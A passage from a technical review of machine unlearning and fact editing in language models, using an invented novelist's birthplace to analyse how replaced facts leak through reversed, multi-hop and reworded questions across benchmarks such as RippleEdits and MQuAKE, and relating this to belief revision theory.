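A reverse question can also fail to reveal the old fact because the model never learned the link in that direction. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent and asked for the celebrity child, it answered correctly 33% of the time, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. They suspect that fewer web pages put the parent first. By the same reasoning, a model may never have learned to recall an obscure novelist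 from a question about Tallinn, and the reverse question would then not reveal the link before or after unlearning.

The gap is smaller in newer models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. In the same study, when models could choose from several possible answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. The models could recognise the answer but couldn't always produce it unaided. If the same holds after unlearning, a test that uses only open-ended reverse questions will underestimate what remains, and a user who supplies a list of Estonian novelists may get Ilves's name from a model that wouldn't have produced it without the list.

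It's less clear whether a model stores the two directions together. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied two training methods that do teach reversal by hiding parts of a sentence and making the model fill them in. Accuracy on reversed facts about fictional celebrities reached 86.4% with one method and 45.0% with the other (the two used different models). Both fell to 0% when the researchers never hid the name, so reversal depended on practice at predicting the name from the description. The activations for a fact were about as far from those for its reverse as from those for other facts. A simple classifier couldn't distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to some unrelated or loosely related fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store two entries, though they only looked for linear structure and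 could have missed a more complicated connection. If they're right, teaching a model the reverse of "Porto" would add an entry and needn't alter the one that leads from Tallinn to Ilves.

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) conjectures that a model represents a person differently as the subject of a sentence and as a word to predict, so what it learns about the person in one role doesn't transfer to the other. This failure doesn't seem inevitable, though. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025, not the team behind answer correction) found that training on a dataset of relations can produce a *bilinear* internal structure, in which a relation such as "parent of" acts roughly as a matrix that connects two entities and can be read in either direction. An edit to one fact carried over to its reverse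 and to facts that depend on it only in models with that structure. So locality depends on how a particular model stores its knowledge as well as on the training objective, but the result comes from a dataset built around relations, and ordinary web text is much messier.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on Berglund and colleagues' celebrity dataset. The model scored close to zero on reversals because it always preferred names it had learned to predict in training, but it scored almost perfectly when all the facts were in the prompt. Fine-tuning alone did produce some correct reversals on a larger dataset, which described 110 categories with made-up names and consistent properties. They suggest that related facts supplied another route to the answer. A real novelist's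 birthplace also has many related facts, which the developers haven't changed, so similar support could help the model retain the original birthplace, Tallinn.

### Where the model looks a fact up

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and it may use a fact in a different layer when a question depends on that fact indirectly. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025, not the Ye and colleagues who sorted unlearning into three families) summarises the usual account, in which the early layers gather information about a person at the last token of the name. The layers' internal networks then add attributes such as a birthplace, and later layers use these to produce the answer. In "Mara Ilves was born in", the model can therefore start looking up the birthplace almost as soon as it has read "Ilves".

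The prompt "The author of *The Salt Road* was born in" does not name the author. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested whether models fill in such a missing name internally. Using a prompt about the mother of the singer of "Superstition", they checked whether the description made the model's internal state point more strongly to Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity. They also checked whether strengthening that signal made the answer more consistent with the model's stored information about Wonder. For some types of relation, they found evidence of both steps in over 80% of prompts. On average, the evidence was substantial for identifying the bridge but only moderate for the next step, and larger models improved only at identifying the bridge.

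Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found that models identify the bridge entity in early layers and retrieve the remaining fact in later ones. They suspected that the later layers sometimes no longer hold the fact the model needs. To test this, they copied the internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the layers in between ran again with the bridge entity already identified. At least one such copy produced the right answer for up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong.

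This may explain why description questions about Ilves leak the old answer. If fine-tuning on "Porto" mostly changes the early layers, where the model processes her name, then a question that names only the book could bypass the change, because the model would identify Ilves only in later layers. It would then use whatever those layers hold about her birthplace, which may still be Tallinn.

This explanation may be wrong or incomplete. Fine-tuning can change every layer, unlike the fact editors that rewrite one or a few, and nobody seems to have measured where a replacement learned by fine-tuning ends up. The results in *Hopping Too Late* also count against the explanation, because later layers that lack the fact would give a wrong answer, not the old one. For the old answer to leak, the model would need a second copy of the birthplace or a direct link between the book and Tallinn. *The Unlearning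 Mirage* has a similar activation analysis, but it used the model before unlearning. Copying the internal state back into an earlier layer of a substituted model would test the explanation directly, since the answer should change from Tallinn to Porto if the location is the cause. The explanation also shouldn't apply to models that write the missing name in their reasoning, as one did for Elon Musk in ShadowBench, because the early layers can then process the name.

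### Facts with many connections

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* comes closest to testing a cause on substitution methods. It found that prompts with higher entanglement scores recovered more facts after the Harry Potter method, but fewer after gradient ascent with a term that limits side effects.

To compute the score, the researchers built one network for each subject. In the Harry Potter network, 1,296 entities are connected by 35,922 links if they appear in the same chapters. The network for US senators from 2000 to 2010 has 1,550 entities and 53,835 links, drawn from Wikipedia articles. Nine measures describe how a prompt sits in its network, and only one of them predicted recall once the others were taken into account:

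$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{n \in N_x} \text{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n,R)}$$

Here $N_x$ is the set of entities that prompt $x$ mentions, $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often it mentions entity $n$, and $\text{hops}(n,R)$ is the distance from $n$ to the nearest member of $R$, a set of central figures. A prompt with two mentions of Harry and one mention of a character one step from a central figure would score $2 + 0.85 = 2.85$.

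The entanglement score is close to a count of the names in the prompt, and it doesn't depend on the model. The average Potter entity is linked to about 55 others, so most are probably within a step or two of a central character, and each mention of an entity that close adds between 0.72 and 1 to the score. One example in the paper looks odd. Its score rises from 1.37 to 71.2 when the prompt is rephrased, but under the printed formula a score of 71.2 would take at least 72 mentions in a single prompt.

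The study attributes the opposite results to how each method affects shared parameters. According to the study, the Harry Potter method overrides the answer but leaves the routes to the fact intact, so a fact with many routes resurfaces more often. Gradient ascent suppresses every fact in the forget set, and a well-connected fact is damaged repeatedly because it shares parameters with many of the others. This is plausible when the forget set covers a whole book series, but the effect should matter much less for a request like Ilves's, where the set contains only one fact.

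To test whether the score causes the difference, the researchers had a language model rewrite prompts to name more or fewer entities, and measured the share of factual content in the answers to the original and rewritten prompts.

| Prompts | Rewritten to | Harry Potter method | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | Raise the score | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| High score | Lower the score | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

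The changes are large and go in the directions that the correlations predict. But the rewrites also changed the content. One turned a sentence about Hermione casting a spell to protect her friends into one that named the spell, two of the friends, the house and the battle. A model can copy those details from the prompt, and the AI judges can't tell copied facts from recalled ones, because their printed instructions ask what percentage of a response is "objectively verifiable" and include only the response. Copying alone wouldn't explain why the same rewrites lowered the scores under gradient ascent, though a model trained to avoid Potter text might well break down when the prompt is full of it.

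The gradient ascent results also conflict with the claimed negative correlation between score and recall. Before any prompts were rewritten, recall was 0.37 on high-score prompts and 0.13 on low-score prompts. Rephrasing prompts as requests from an authority gave them the highest average score of any style, yet recall rose by 5 to 17 points in all eight combinations of model and subject.

It's also uncertain how closely the "Harry Potter method" here matches the original. One of the eight unlearned models was Eldan and Russinovich's own release. The researchers made the other seven, using a learning rate a hundred times higher, and their appendix calls the original approach "gradient-ascent-based", which it isn't. On the two largest models, the method reduced direct recall of facts about senators by only 8 and 5 points. Any correlation that remains in those two models may be there because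 so little was unlearned.

If the result is right, it seems to conflict with the explanation based on the training signal. Training that ties generic answers to contexts full of Potter names should produce more generic answers when a prompt contains more of those names, and here the extra names led to more true answers. The result and the explanation could both be right if the generic answers are tied to particular phrasings and the extra names trigger associations that the training didn't change. But copying from the prompt would produce the same pattern, so this study can't distinguish between the two.

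### One form of question

Training examples usually come in a single form, such as a question and its answer. Ye and colleagues argue that forgetting should not depend on form, since a user can ask for the same fact in endless ways, and they call this dependence "form-dependent bias". Their benchmark, ORT, asks about 200 famous people in four forms: an ordinary question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question, and a question the model must answer character by character. The multiple-choice and blank-filling versions ask for the same facts, as do the ordinary and spelled-out versions. The forms in each pair differ in whether the model has to produce the words that unlearning made less likely, so a model that can no longer write "1947" for Stephen King's year of birth may still answer "A" when 1947 is option A.

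The table shows the percentage drop in the probability of the correct answer on Llama3-8B. The figures in brackets are for facts the model should have kept.

| Method | Ordinary question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 (8) | 49 (21) | 20 (8) | 15 (4) |
| NPO | 47 (6) | 53 (21) | 20 (7) | 17 (5) |
| Refusal training | 58 (48) | 34 (29) | 6 (5) | 19 (14) |
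| DPO | 49 (33) | 27 (20) | 4 (1) | 12 (6) |
| Concept redirection | 71 (3) | 60 (8) | 25 (3) | 29 (2) |

Refusal training and DPO, which use question-answer pairs, work best on ordinary questions and have almost no effect on multiple choice. But refusal training suppressed answers the model was meant to retain nearly as much as those it was meant to forget, so it mostly taught the model to refuse questions in that form, whoever they were about. Gradient ascent and NPO, which train on running text, work about equally well on questions and fill-in-the-blank prompts, but become less effective when the answer requires different tokens.

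Part of the gap between multiple-choice and ordinary questions arises because a model can guess multiple-choice answers correctly. Llama started at 71%, and if the questions have four options, a model that has forgotten everything would still score about 25%. The largest possible relative fall is then about 65%, and gradient ascent's 20% is nearly a third of that. Accounting for guessing narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

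None of those four methods trains an invented answer. Concept redirection, which Ye and colleagues introduce, comes closer to doing so. It averages the model's activations at the last token of "Stephen King" over five sentences, then adjusts one weight matrix in one layer so that this average leads to the internal state for another person, such as Donald Trump. This takes 21 seconds and no training. The altered model answered *The Art of the Deal* when asked for King's first published novel, and Queens, New York, when asked where his family settled when he was 11. A single change therefore produced mutually consistent answers to several questions, which training on separate invented answers doesn't guarantee.

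Ye and colleagues found that redirection worked best in fairly early layers and less well in later ones, which fits the idea that models identify a person early. This is probably also a weakness, because the change responds to the activation for the name. The example questions in the paper all contain the name, so the study doesn't show whether "the writer of *The Shining*" would lead to King or to Trump. Redirection also replaces the whole person, so if an author wanted a model to forget only her birthplace, it would lose what it knows about her books as well.

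In a related experiment on undoing unlearning, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) fine-tuned an unlearned model on two kinds of text, one with the sentence structure of the original forget set and one phrased like the test questions. The first restored the forgotten information almost completely in about 24 steps, and the second did much less. Unlearning seems to be tied partly to sentence structure. A developer who replaced Ilves's birthplace using sentences of the form "X was born in Y" might weaken the replacement later by fine-tuning on other people's biographies, though this experiment, too, has yet to be run on a substituted fact.

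## What does fact editing show about consequences that fail to follow?

Fact editing changes one stored fact and, like substitution, installs a specific new answer, so a model that used to answer "Tallinn" now answers "Porto". Most editors calculate a small change to a few of the model's parameters. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether the model's answers about facts that depend on the edited one change too.

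ROME (rank-one model editing), the best-known editor, changes one matrix $W$ in one layer. When the model reads the last token of "Mara Ilves", that layer holds a vector $k$ that identifies her, called the key. It multiplies the key by $W$ to get the value, a vector that carries what the layer recalls about her. ROME finds a value $v^*$ that makes the model answer "Porto", then sets

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

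where $C$ summarises the keys that a sample of other text produces. Multiplying both sides by $k$ gives $\hat W k = v^*$, so her name now leads to Porto. For any other key $k'$, the output moves in the same direction by an amount proportional to $(C^{-1}k)^\top k'$, which is large only if $k'$ resembles $k$. The phrase "the author of *The Salt Road*" produces a different key in that layer, so the formula gives little reason to expect "Porto" there.

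Most comparisons also include two other editing methods, MEMIT and MEND. MEMIT spreads the same kind of change over several layers and can insert many facts at once. MEND trains a second network to make an ordinary fine-tuning step more targeted.

An edit succeeds when the model answers "Portugal" instead of "Estonia" for Ilves's country of birth, while unlearning only requires the model to stop answering "Estonia". When an edited model fails a multi-hop question, the failure is therefore a leak only if the model gives the old answer, and most editing papers don't report how often that happens.

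### Six tests of an edit

Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark called RippleEdits around six tests. Their running example gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts that follow by a rule | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
| Compositionality I | A chain with the edited fact first | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
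| Compositionality II | A chain with the edited fact last | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The same fact under another name | Prince Roger Nelson's siblings include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Other correct answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Facts that shouldn't change | Prince's mother is the same |

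For Ilves, "In which country was Mara Ilves born?" tests compositionality I, and "Where was the author of *The Salt Road* born?" tests compositionality II. The last row of the table is debatable because Cohen and colleagues describe a rule that siblings share a mother, and under it Prince should acquire Carminowe's mother. The meaning of "ripple effect" varies. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for unwanted damage to other facts, which an editor should eliminate.

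The facts come from Wikidata, a public database of triples. They include 2,000 recent changes, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects. For the random and popular facts, the researchers made false edits by using the answer from another fact with the same relation, such as London as the capital of France. They wrote rules and question templates by hand for 54 relations, which gave about 19 to 27 test questions per edit. In a manual check of 200 questions, all made sense and 98.5% were grammatical.

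Cohen and colleagues then filtered the data separately for each model. They counted an edit only if the model gave the new answer to the direct question, and they kept a test question only if the unedited model already knew the facts needed to answer it. For example, before asking about a person's new siblings, they checked that the model could name the new parent's children. For GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, this left about a third of the questions about recent and random facts and 76% of those about popular subjects.

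Averaged over the six tests, the three editors scored between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the type of fact. These averages overstate how well the editors handled the consequences of an edit. MEMIT on GPT-2 averaged 49.6% on popular subjects, much of it from perfect scores on subject aliasing and preservation, but it scored only 6.7% on logical generalisation, 45.2% on compositionality I and 21.2% on compositionality II. Logical generalisation was especially hard for popular subjects. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% on this test for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on a popular subject.

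### How often the old answer returns

The results most relevant to unlearning come from Cohen and colleagues' error analysis. For each combination of model and method, they sampled 200 test questions that the edited model got wrong and sorted the answers into three groups. After ROME edits, the model gave the old answer in 27% of the failures on GPT-2, 24% on GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and 20.5% on LLaMA (7 billion). In the other failures, it declined to answer, gave another wrong answer or produced unrelated text.

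The old answer probably accounts for a larger share of the failures on questions about consequences. On the preservation and relation specificity tests, the old answer is correct, so a failure can't be a return of the old answer. Those two tests make up between a fifth and a third of all the questions. If they also made up a quarter of the failures, the old answer would account for about 36% of the remaining failures on GPT-2. ROME failed about 62% of the composition questions on that model, so the old answer would have returned on roughly a fifth of those questions. This is a rough estimate for a small, old model, but it's a more useful guide to leaks than the 62% failure rate.

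### Putting the new fact in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues also tried adding the new fact to the prompt without changing the model's parameters. For Ilves, the prompt would begin "Imagine that Porto would have been the birthplace of Mara Ilves" and continue with the question. Averaged over the three types of fact, this in-context editing beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, it averaged between 77.7% and 90.3%.

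In-context editing's failures were also less likely than ROME's to be leaks. Only 10% of them on GPT-NeoX and 11% on LLaMA brought back the old answer, while 65% and 71% were refusals to answer. Refusals count as failures in editing but would be acceptable after unlearning. The advantage over ROME makes sense, because a model can use a fact in its prompt at any point in a chain of reasoning, whatever form the question takes. Similarly, Lampinen and colleagues found that Gemini could infer the reverse of a fact given in its prompt, but not the reverse of one it had been fine-tuned on.

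The comparison between in-context editing and ROME is limited because Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits, so they may have tested the two methods on different sets of questions. They left out in-context results for GPT-2 and GPT-J because at most 20% of the edits were testable.

*RippleCoT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that on RippleEdits, in-context editing scored lower than ROME and MEMIT with GPT-J (26.1% against 48.4% and 50.2%) but higher with Vicuna-7B, a model trained to follow instructions (82.0% against 68.7% and 59.3%). On MQuAKE's multi-hop questions, however, in-context editing did much better with GPT-J (67.2%) than with Vicuna (20.6%). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-J did worse on RippleEdits because it is bad at following an instruction to imagine something. The method's advantage probably depends on the wording of the prompt and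 the questions as well as on the model.

In-context editing is also a poor way to make a model forget a fact. The old fact stays in the parameters, and anyone who can run the model without the added sentence will get "Tallinn" again.

### Chains of two to four hops

Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE to test fact editing, and others later used it to test unlearning. It changes one to four facts in a chain. In one example, the creator of *WALL-E* changes from Andrew Stanton to James Watt, and the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, moves to Beijing. If asked where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters, the model should then answer Beijing instead of Emeryville, where Pixar is.

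The table shows GPT-J's accuracy in per cent. The first row gives the unedited model's accuracy on the old answers, and the other rows count only the new answers as correct. In the last three columns, the model wrote out its reasoning before it answered.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | All chains, no reasoning | 2 hops, with reasoning | 3 hops, with reasoning | 4 hops, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
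| No editing | – | 40.5 | 39.5 | 31.1 | 52.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.3 | 13.4 | 9.6 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 37.3 | 10.0 | 7.7 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 4.7 | 5.1 |

The problem is clearest with MEMIT. In 91.3% of the chains, the edited model could recall every fact when asked about each one separately, yet it answered only 7.0% of the chained questions. Fine-tuning is the closest method here to substitution, but its result is weak evidence about substitution because Zhong and colleagues changed only one layer and limited how far its parameters could move, and the model learned fewer than half of the new facts.

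The leak rate must also be lower than the 93% failure rate. The unedited model gave the old answer to only 40.5% of the chains, and there is no reason why editing one of the facts would make it do so more often. A more realistic ceiling is about 40%, and the true rate could be much lower.

Longer chains give a model more opportunities to fail. If every hop succeeded independently and equally often, ROME's 37.3% on two hops would imply about 61% per hop, 23% on three hops and 14% on four. The actual figures for three and four hops are lower, probably because longer chains also contain more edits. In the set that Zhong and colleagues tested, two-hop chains average 1.5 edited facts, three-hop chains 1.9 and four-hop chains 3.1. With written reasoning, ROME's accuracy was 23.7% on chains with one edit, 26.5% with two, 8.2% with three and 5.0% with four, so the number of edits may matter as much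 as the length.

The unedited model did best on four-hop questions, so length alone doesn't make questions harder for it. Many of those chains may end in an easily guessed answer, such as a continent or an official language. MEND's accuracy doesn't fall steadily with length either.

When GPT-J writes out its reasoning, it scores 37.3% on two-hop questions after ROME edits, almost as high as the unedited model's 39.5%. The edited fact therefore carries through a short chain nearly as well as the original did, presumably because the model names the bridge entity along the way. This is the nearest thing to evidence that a substituted model that reasons in writing would answer "Porto" to a question that never names Ilves. But the result comes from fact editing rather than unlearning, and another editor, MEMIT, did much worse on the same questions.

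Zhong and colleagues also tested 1,868 real changes, such as a new head of government. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT recalled all of these edited facts but answered only 0.3% of the chains correctly without written reasoning. With written reasoning, accuracy was 11.3% for ROME and 4.8% for MEMIT, compared with 46.8% for the unedited model.

### What newer editors have changed

Later editors mostly try to do less damage to other facts. AlphaEdit restricts the change in $W$ to directions that unrelated facts don't use. SUIT (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) also removes from the key whatever it shares with many other entities. It then limits the change in the layer's output to two directions, one meant to make the new answer more likely and the other to make the old one less likely. After 1,000 SUIT edits, the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 gave the new answer to 99.7% of direct questions and 90.3% of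 paraphrases.

Park and colleagues tested 100 edits about popular subjects on RippleEdits. The table compares their results with two results from Cohen and colleagues, also on popular subjects, all in per cent.

| Test | MEMIT on GPT-2 (2023) | New fact in GPT-3's prompt (2023) | MEMIT (2025) | AlphaEdit (2025) | SUIT (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 6.7 | 31.0 | 18.8 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
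| Compositionality I (edited fact first) | 45.2 | 86.1 | 25.6 | 48.2 | 49.7 |
| Compositionality II (edited fact last) | 21.2 | 65.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Subject aliasing | 100 | 100 | 13.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 100 | 100 | 7.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 24.3 | 83.8 | 22.0 | 59.7 | 50.0 |

The columns come from different models, and Park and colleagues don't name the one they used for this test, so small differences mean little. Still, there is no sign of a large improvement between 2023 and 2025. Models edited with SUIT and AlphaEdit fail about three quarters of the logical questions and half of the chains that begin with the edited fact. Adding the fact to GPT-3's prompt scored higher on every test of a consequence. MEMIT's low scores on subject aliasing and preservation suggest that the edits damaged the model in general, since Cohen and colleagues found no aliasing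 score below 86.8%.

All three of the 2025 scores on compositionality II are zero. In the Prince example, the model would know that Prince founded Paisley Park Records and would give Carminowe as Prince's sibling, but wouldn't mention Carminowe when asked about the founder's siblings. Three zeros are a little suspicious, because MEMIT scored 21.2% in 2023. Park and colleagues don't report how many questions remained after filtering, so the zeros may rest on very few. They also don't report what the models said instead, so the zeros aren't a leak rate.

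A later result makes very low scores on this test more believable. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-J on two-hop MQuAKE questions after ROME had edited one of the two facts. The model had to answer without written reasoning. An edit in layer 5 gave the correct new answer to 28.3% of the questions when the edited fact came first in the chain, but to only 3.9% when it came second. An edit in layer 20 did better when the edited fact came second (10.0%) than when it came first (3.3%). The three editors in the 2025 test all write their changes into layer 8 or earlier.

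He and colleagues attribute this to the pattern that *Hopping Too Late* describes, in which the model needs the second fact only in later layers, so an edit in layer 5 comes too early. But later edits depend more on the wording of the question. The keys for a prompt and its paraphrase had a cosine similarity (1 means that they point the same way) of about 0.80 at layer 5 and 0.50 at layer 25. After an edit to the last fact in the chain, accuracy on a paraphrase of the direct question was 79.7% at layer 5 and 28.1% at layer 20. Dividing chain accuracy by paraphrase accuracy gives about 5% at layer 5 and 36% at layer 20, a much larger difference than in raw chain accuracy.

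This supports the idea that where a change is made helps to keep it local, at least for an editing method whose changes have a known location. Fine-tuning on "Porto" doesn't necessarily have the same weakness.

Chains that begin with the edited fact can also fail because the edit is too strong. If an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building, the model may answer "Eiffel Tower" instead of "France" when asked which country the tallest building is in. When He and colleagues removed the intermediate answer from the model's options, correct answers after an edit in layer 5 rose from 85 to 121, matching the unedited model. (Their accuracy table implies 68 correct answers before the removal, not 85, so the two analyses may have used different questions.) So in many of these failures, the old fact has not leaked and the model does know the consequence.

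After an edit with ROME, the old answer remained among the ten most likely next tokens in 46% of the cases that He and colleagues examined. They suggest that ROME adds a stronger competing signal without erasing the original fact. But a user wouldn't necessarily see an answer in the top ten, and a model that had never learned the fact might also rank a plausible answer that highly. He and colleagues tested only ROME, on GPT-J, a small model from 2021.

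### Could the unedited model have answered?

All these tests may count gaps in the model's knowledge as failures of the editing method. If a model doesn't know which country Porto is in, it can't answer "Portugal" however well the edit worked. To avoid this, Zhong and colleagues discarded every chain that contained a fact GPT-J couldn't recall. They applied the same check to the unedited facts in the new chain.

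That filter checks that the model knows each fact, but not that it can combine them, and the unedited model still failed 59.5% of the chains. An editor's score should therefore be compared with 40.5%, not 100%, and MEMIT reached about a sixth of that. The filter was also specific to GPT-J. When Zhong and colleagues ran the same questions on Vicuna-7B, the unedited model knew all the facts in only 62.4% of the chains.

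Cohen and colleagues avoid the second gap by filtering the questions separately for each model. The drawback is that each model gets different questions, and those that remain tend to be about well-known facts. On GPT-3, 94% of the questions about popular subjects passed the filter, compared with 55% of those about recent facts.

A filter can also discard facts that the model does know. Park and colleagues filtered CounterFact, a benchmark of false edits to sentences, to keep only the facts that the unedited model could produce. They dropped the filter for zsRE, a benchmark of questions, because an equivalent one would have left 144 of 19,086 items for LLaMA3. The model often began its reply with a word like "the" or answered in a full sentence, so its reply didn't match the short answer in the dataset.

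In an unlearning test, questions that the original model couldn't answer lower the leak rate even if the method removed nothing.

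## How far must a replacement spread to be coherent?

Cohen and colleagues wrote rules by hand to decide which answers should change after an edit. A developer who replaces Mara Ilves's birthplace has to make the same decision, and logic determines only part of it. Her country of birth has to change and her citizenship may change, but several answers are possible for her twin brother's birthplace.

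### What follows from Porto

The notation that Wu and colleagues used for deducing a deleted fact also works in the other direction. As before, $K$ is the model's facts, $k$ the target fact and $\Omega$ everything that the rules $R$ can derive. With $k^*$ for the replacement, its consequences are

$$\Omega\big((K\setminus\{k\})\cup\{k^*\},\,R\big)\;\setminus\;\Omega\big(K\setminus\{k\},\,R\big)$$

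which means everything that follows once Porto joins the retained facts and didn't follow before. A coherent speaker would be committed to all of it, though a model may output none of it. The philosopher Isaac Levi made a similar point about people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). Our beliefs commit us to all their logical consequences, and we usually fall short.

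For Ilves, the consequences work out as follows.

- **Country of birth.** Porto is in Portugal, so she was born in Portugal. The model has probably also stored "born in Estonia" as a separate fact, and the two can't both be true, so Estonia has to go. (Moving Porto to Estonia would also remove the contradiction, but it would wreck the model's geography for the sake of one novelist.)
- **Citizenship.** Most people are citizens of the country they were born in, but a child of Estonian parents can be born in Porto and still be an Estonian citizen. "Estonian novelist" can therefore stay.
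- **Her twin brother.** If twins share a birthplace and he was born in Tallinn, then so was she, which contradicts Porto. Either his birthplace changes too or he stops being her twin.

The length of this list depends on the replacement. If the developer picks Tartu, another Estonian city, her country of birth, citizenship and surname all still fit, and only the twin needs attention. But a user would still learn that she comes from Estonia, which is much of what "Tallinn" revealed. A replacement that requires few other changes tends to leave more of the old fact in place.

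### Several stories fit the same replacement

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1980s under the name belief revision. The dominant theory, AGM, takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It distinguishes *contraction*, which removes a belief and adds nothing, from *revision*, which adds a belief and removes whatever conflicts with it. Revision is contraction followed by addition:

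$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

Here $K*p$ is the revised set of beliefs, $\div$ stands for contraction and $\neg p$ means "not $p$". Substitution resembles revision, while refusal resembles contraction because the model stops outputting Tallinn and outputs no other answer in its place.

The difficulty lies in the contraction step. Take four beliefs: Mara was born in Tallinn, her brother is her twin, he was born in Tallinn, and twins share a birthplace. To make room for Porto, the model has to give up the belief about Mara and at least one of the others, since those three together imply it. So there are three largest sets of beliefs that can survive, which the theory calls *remainders*:

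| What the model gives up, besides Mara's birthplace | The resulting story |
|---|---|
| He was born in Tallinn | Both twins were born in Porto |
| He is her twin | He is an ordinary brother, born in Tallinn |
| Twins share a birthplace | Their mother gave birth to twins in two cities |

Each minimal set that Wu and colleagues look for contains exactly the facts that some remainder leaves out.

AGM assumes a selection function that picks the best remainders, but it doesn't define what makes one best. One popular answer is to give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power, so that general laws outlast single facts. This rules out the story in which twins have different birthplaces and leaves the developer to choose between the other two. AGM also allows the cautious choice of keeping only what the selected remainders have in common. This would remove from the model both the claim that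 he is her twin and the claim that he was born in Tallinn.

The same difficulty comes up in the philosophy of "what if" statements. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, someone supposes they struck a match in a dark room. That supposition is consistent with "the room is dark" and with "the room is dark only if I did not strike the match", but not with both together. Similarly, "he is her twin" and "he was born in Tallinn" are each consistent with the replacement, Porto, but not together. A check that compares the replacement with one retained fact at a time would pass both and miss the contradiction.

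In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that fact editing has inherited these problems. Suppose a model learns from a reliable source that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else, and it's unclear how probable it should now be that Obama is American. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing whichever possible world is most similar to the actual one. Hase and colleagues find that this gives sensible answers in some cases, but that in others nobody can say which world is more similar. For example, I doubt that anyone has a principled way to decide whether a world where Ilves's twin was also born in Porto is closer to ours than one where he is a brother but not a twin.

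Hase and colleagues also point out that two agents can rationally draw different conclusions from the same new fact if their background beliefs differ. A model trained on text about the mother's job in a Tallinn hospital has more to reconcile with the replacement, Porto, than a model that wasn't.

Part of the problem is that an edit comes without context. One more sentence would settle most of the open questions about Ilves. If the training text said that her mother went into labour while visiting Porto, both twins would have been born there, both could still be Estonian, and the mother could keep her job in Tallinn. The developer would then be choosing a story that includes the birthplace.

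### A test with known right answers

Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which the right amount of change is known. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from Wikidata, covering about 100,000 facts, and made some properties depend on others. One of these dependencies runs from place of birth to citizenship. They trained a small language model (83 million parameters) on the sentences and fitted a Bayesian model, which works out probabilities by counting, to the same data. After an edit, the Bayesian model gives the probability that each dependent answer should have:

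$$p(o_d \mid s, r_d) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid r_d, r_u, o_u)\; p(o_u \mid s, r_u)$$

Here $s$ is the subject, $o_u$ is a possible birthplace, $o_d$ is a possible citizenship, and $r_u$ and $r_d$ are the two relations. As an invented example, suppose that after the edit Ilves's birthplace is Porto with a probability of 0.95 and Tallinn with a probability of 0.05. Suppose also that 90% of people born in Porto are Portuguese citizens and almost nobody born in Tallinn is. Ilves should then be a Portuguese citizen with a probability of about 0.86.

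The researchers edited the language model by fine-tuning a small add-on to its parameters, which is close to plain substitution. The model always gave the new answer to the edited question. But when the edit should also have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model got that answer right only 1% of the time. Its accuracy on the same kind of question about other subjects stayed at 98%, so general damage can't explain the failure. The model most likely kept giving the old answer.

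The model was tiny and broke basic rules of probability even before the edit, so a larger one might do better, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge. Their standard is also too strict for facts about a real person. The formula predicts citizenship from birthplace alone, but it is reasonable for a model trained on many mentions of "Estonian novelist Mara Ilves" to keep calling her Estonian. Even in the artificial world, the accuracy figures seem to imply that the most likely dependent answer changed in only about a fifth of cases, assuming the other answers were unaffected.

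### Three places to stop

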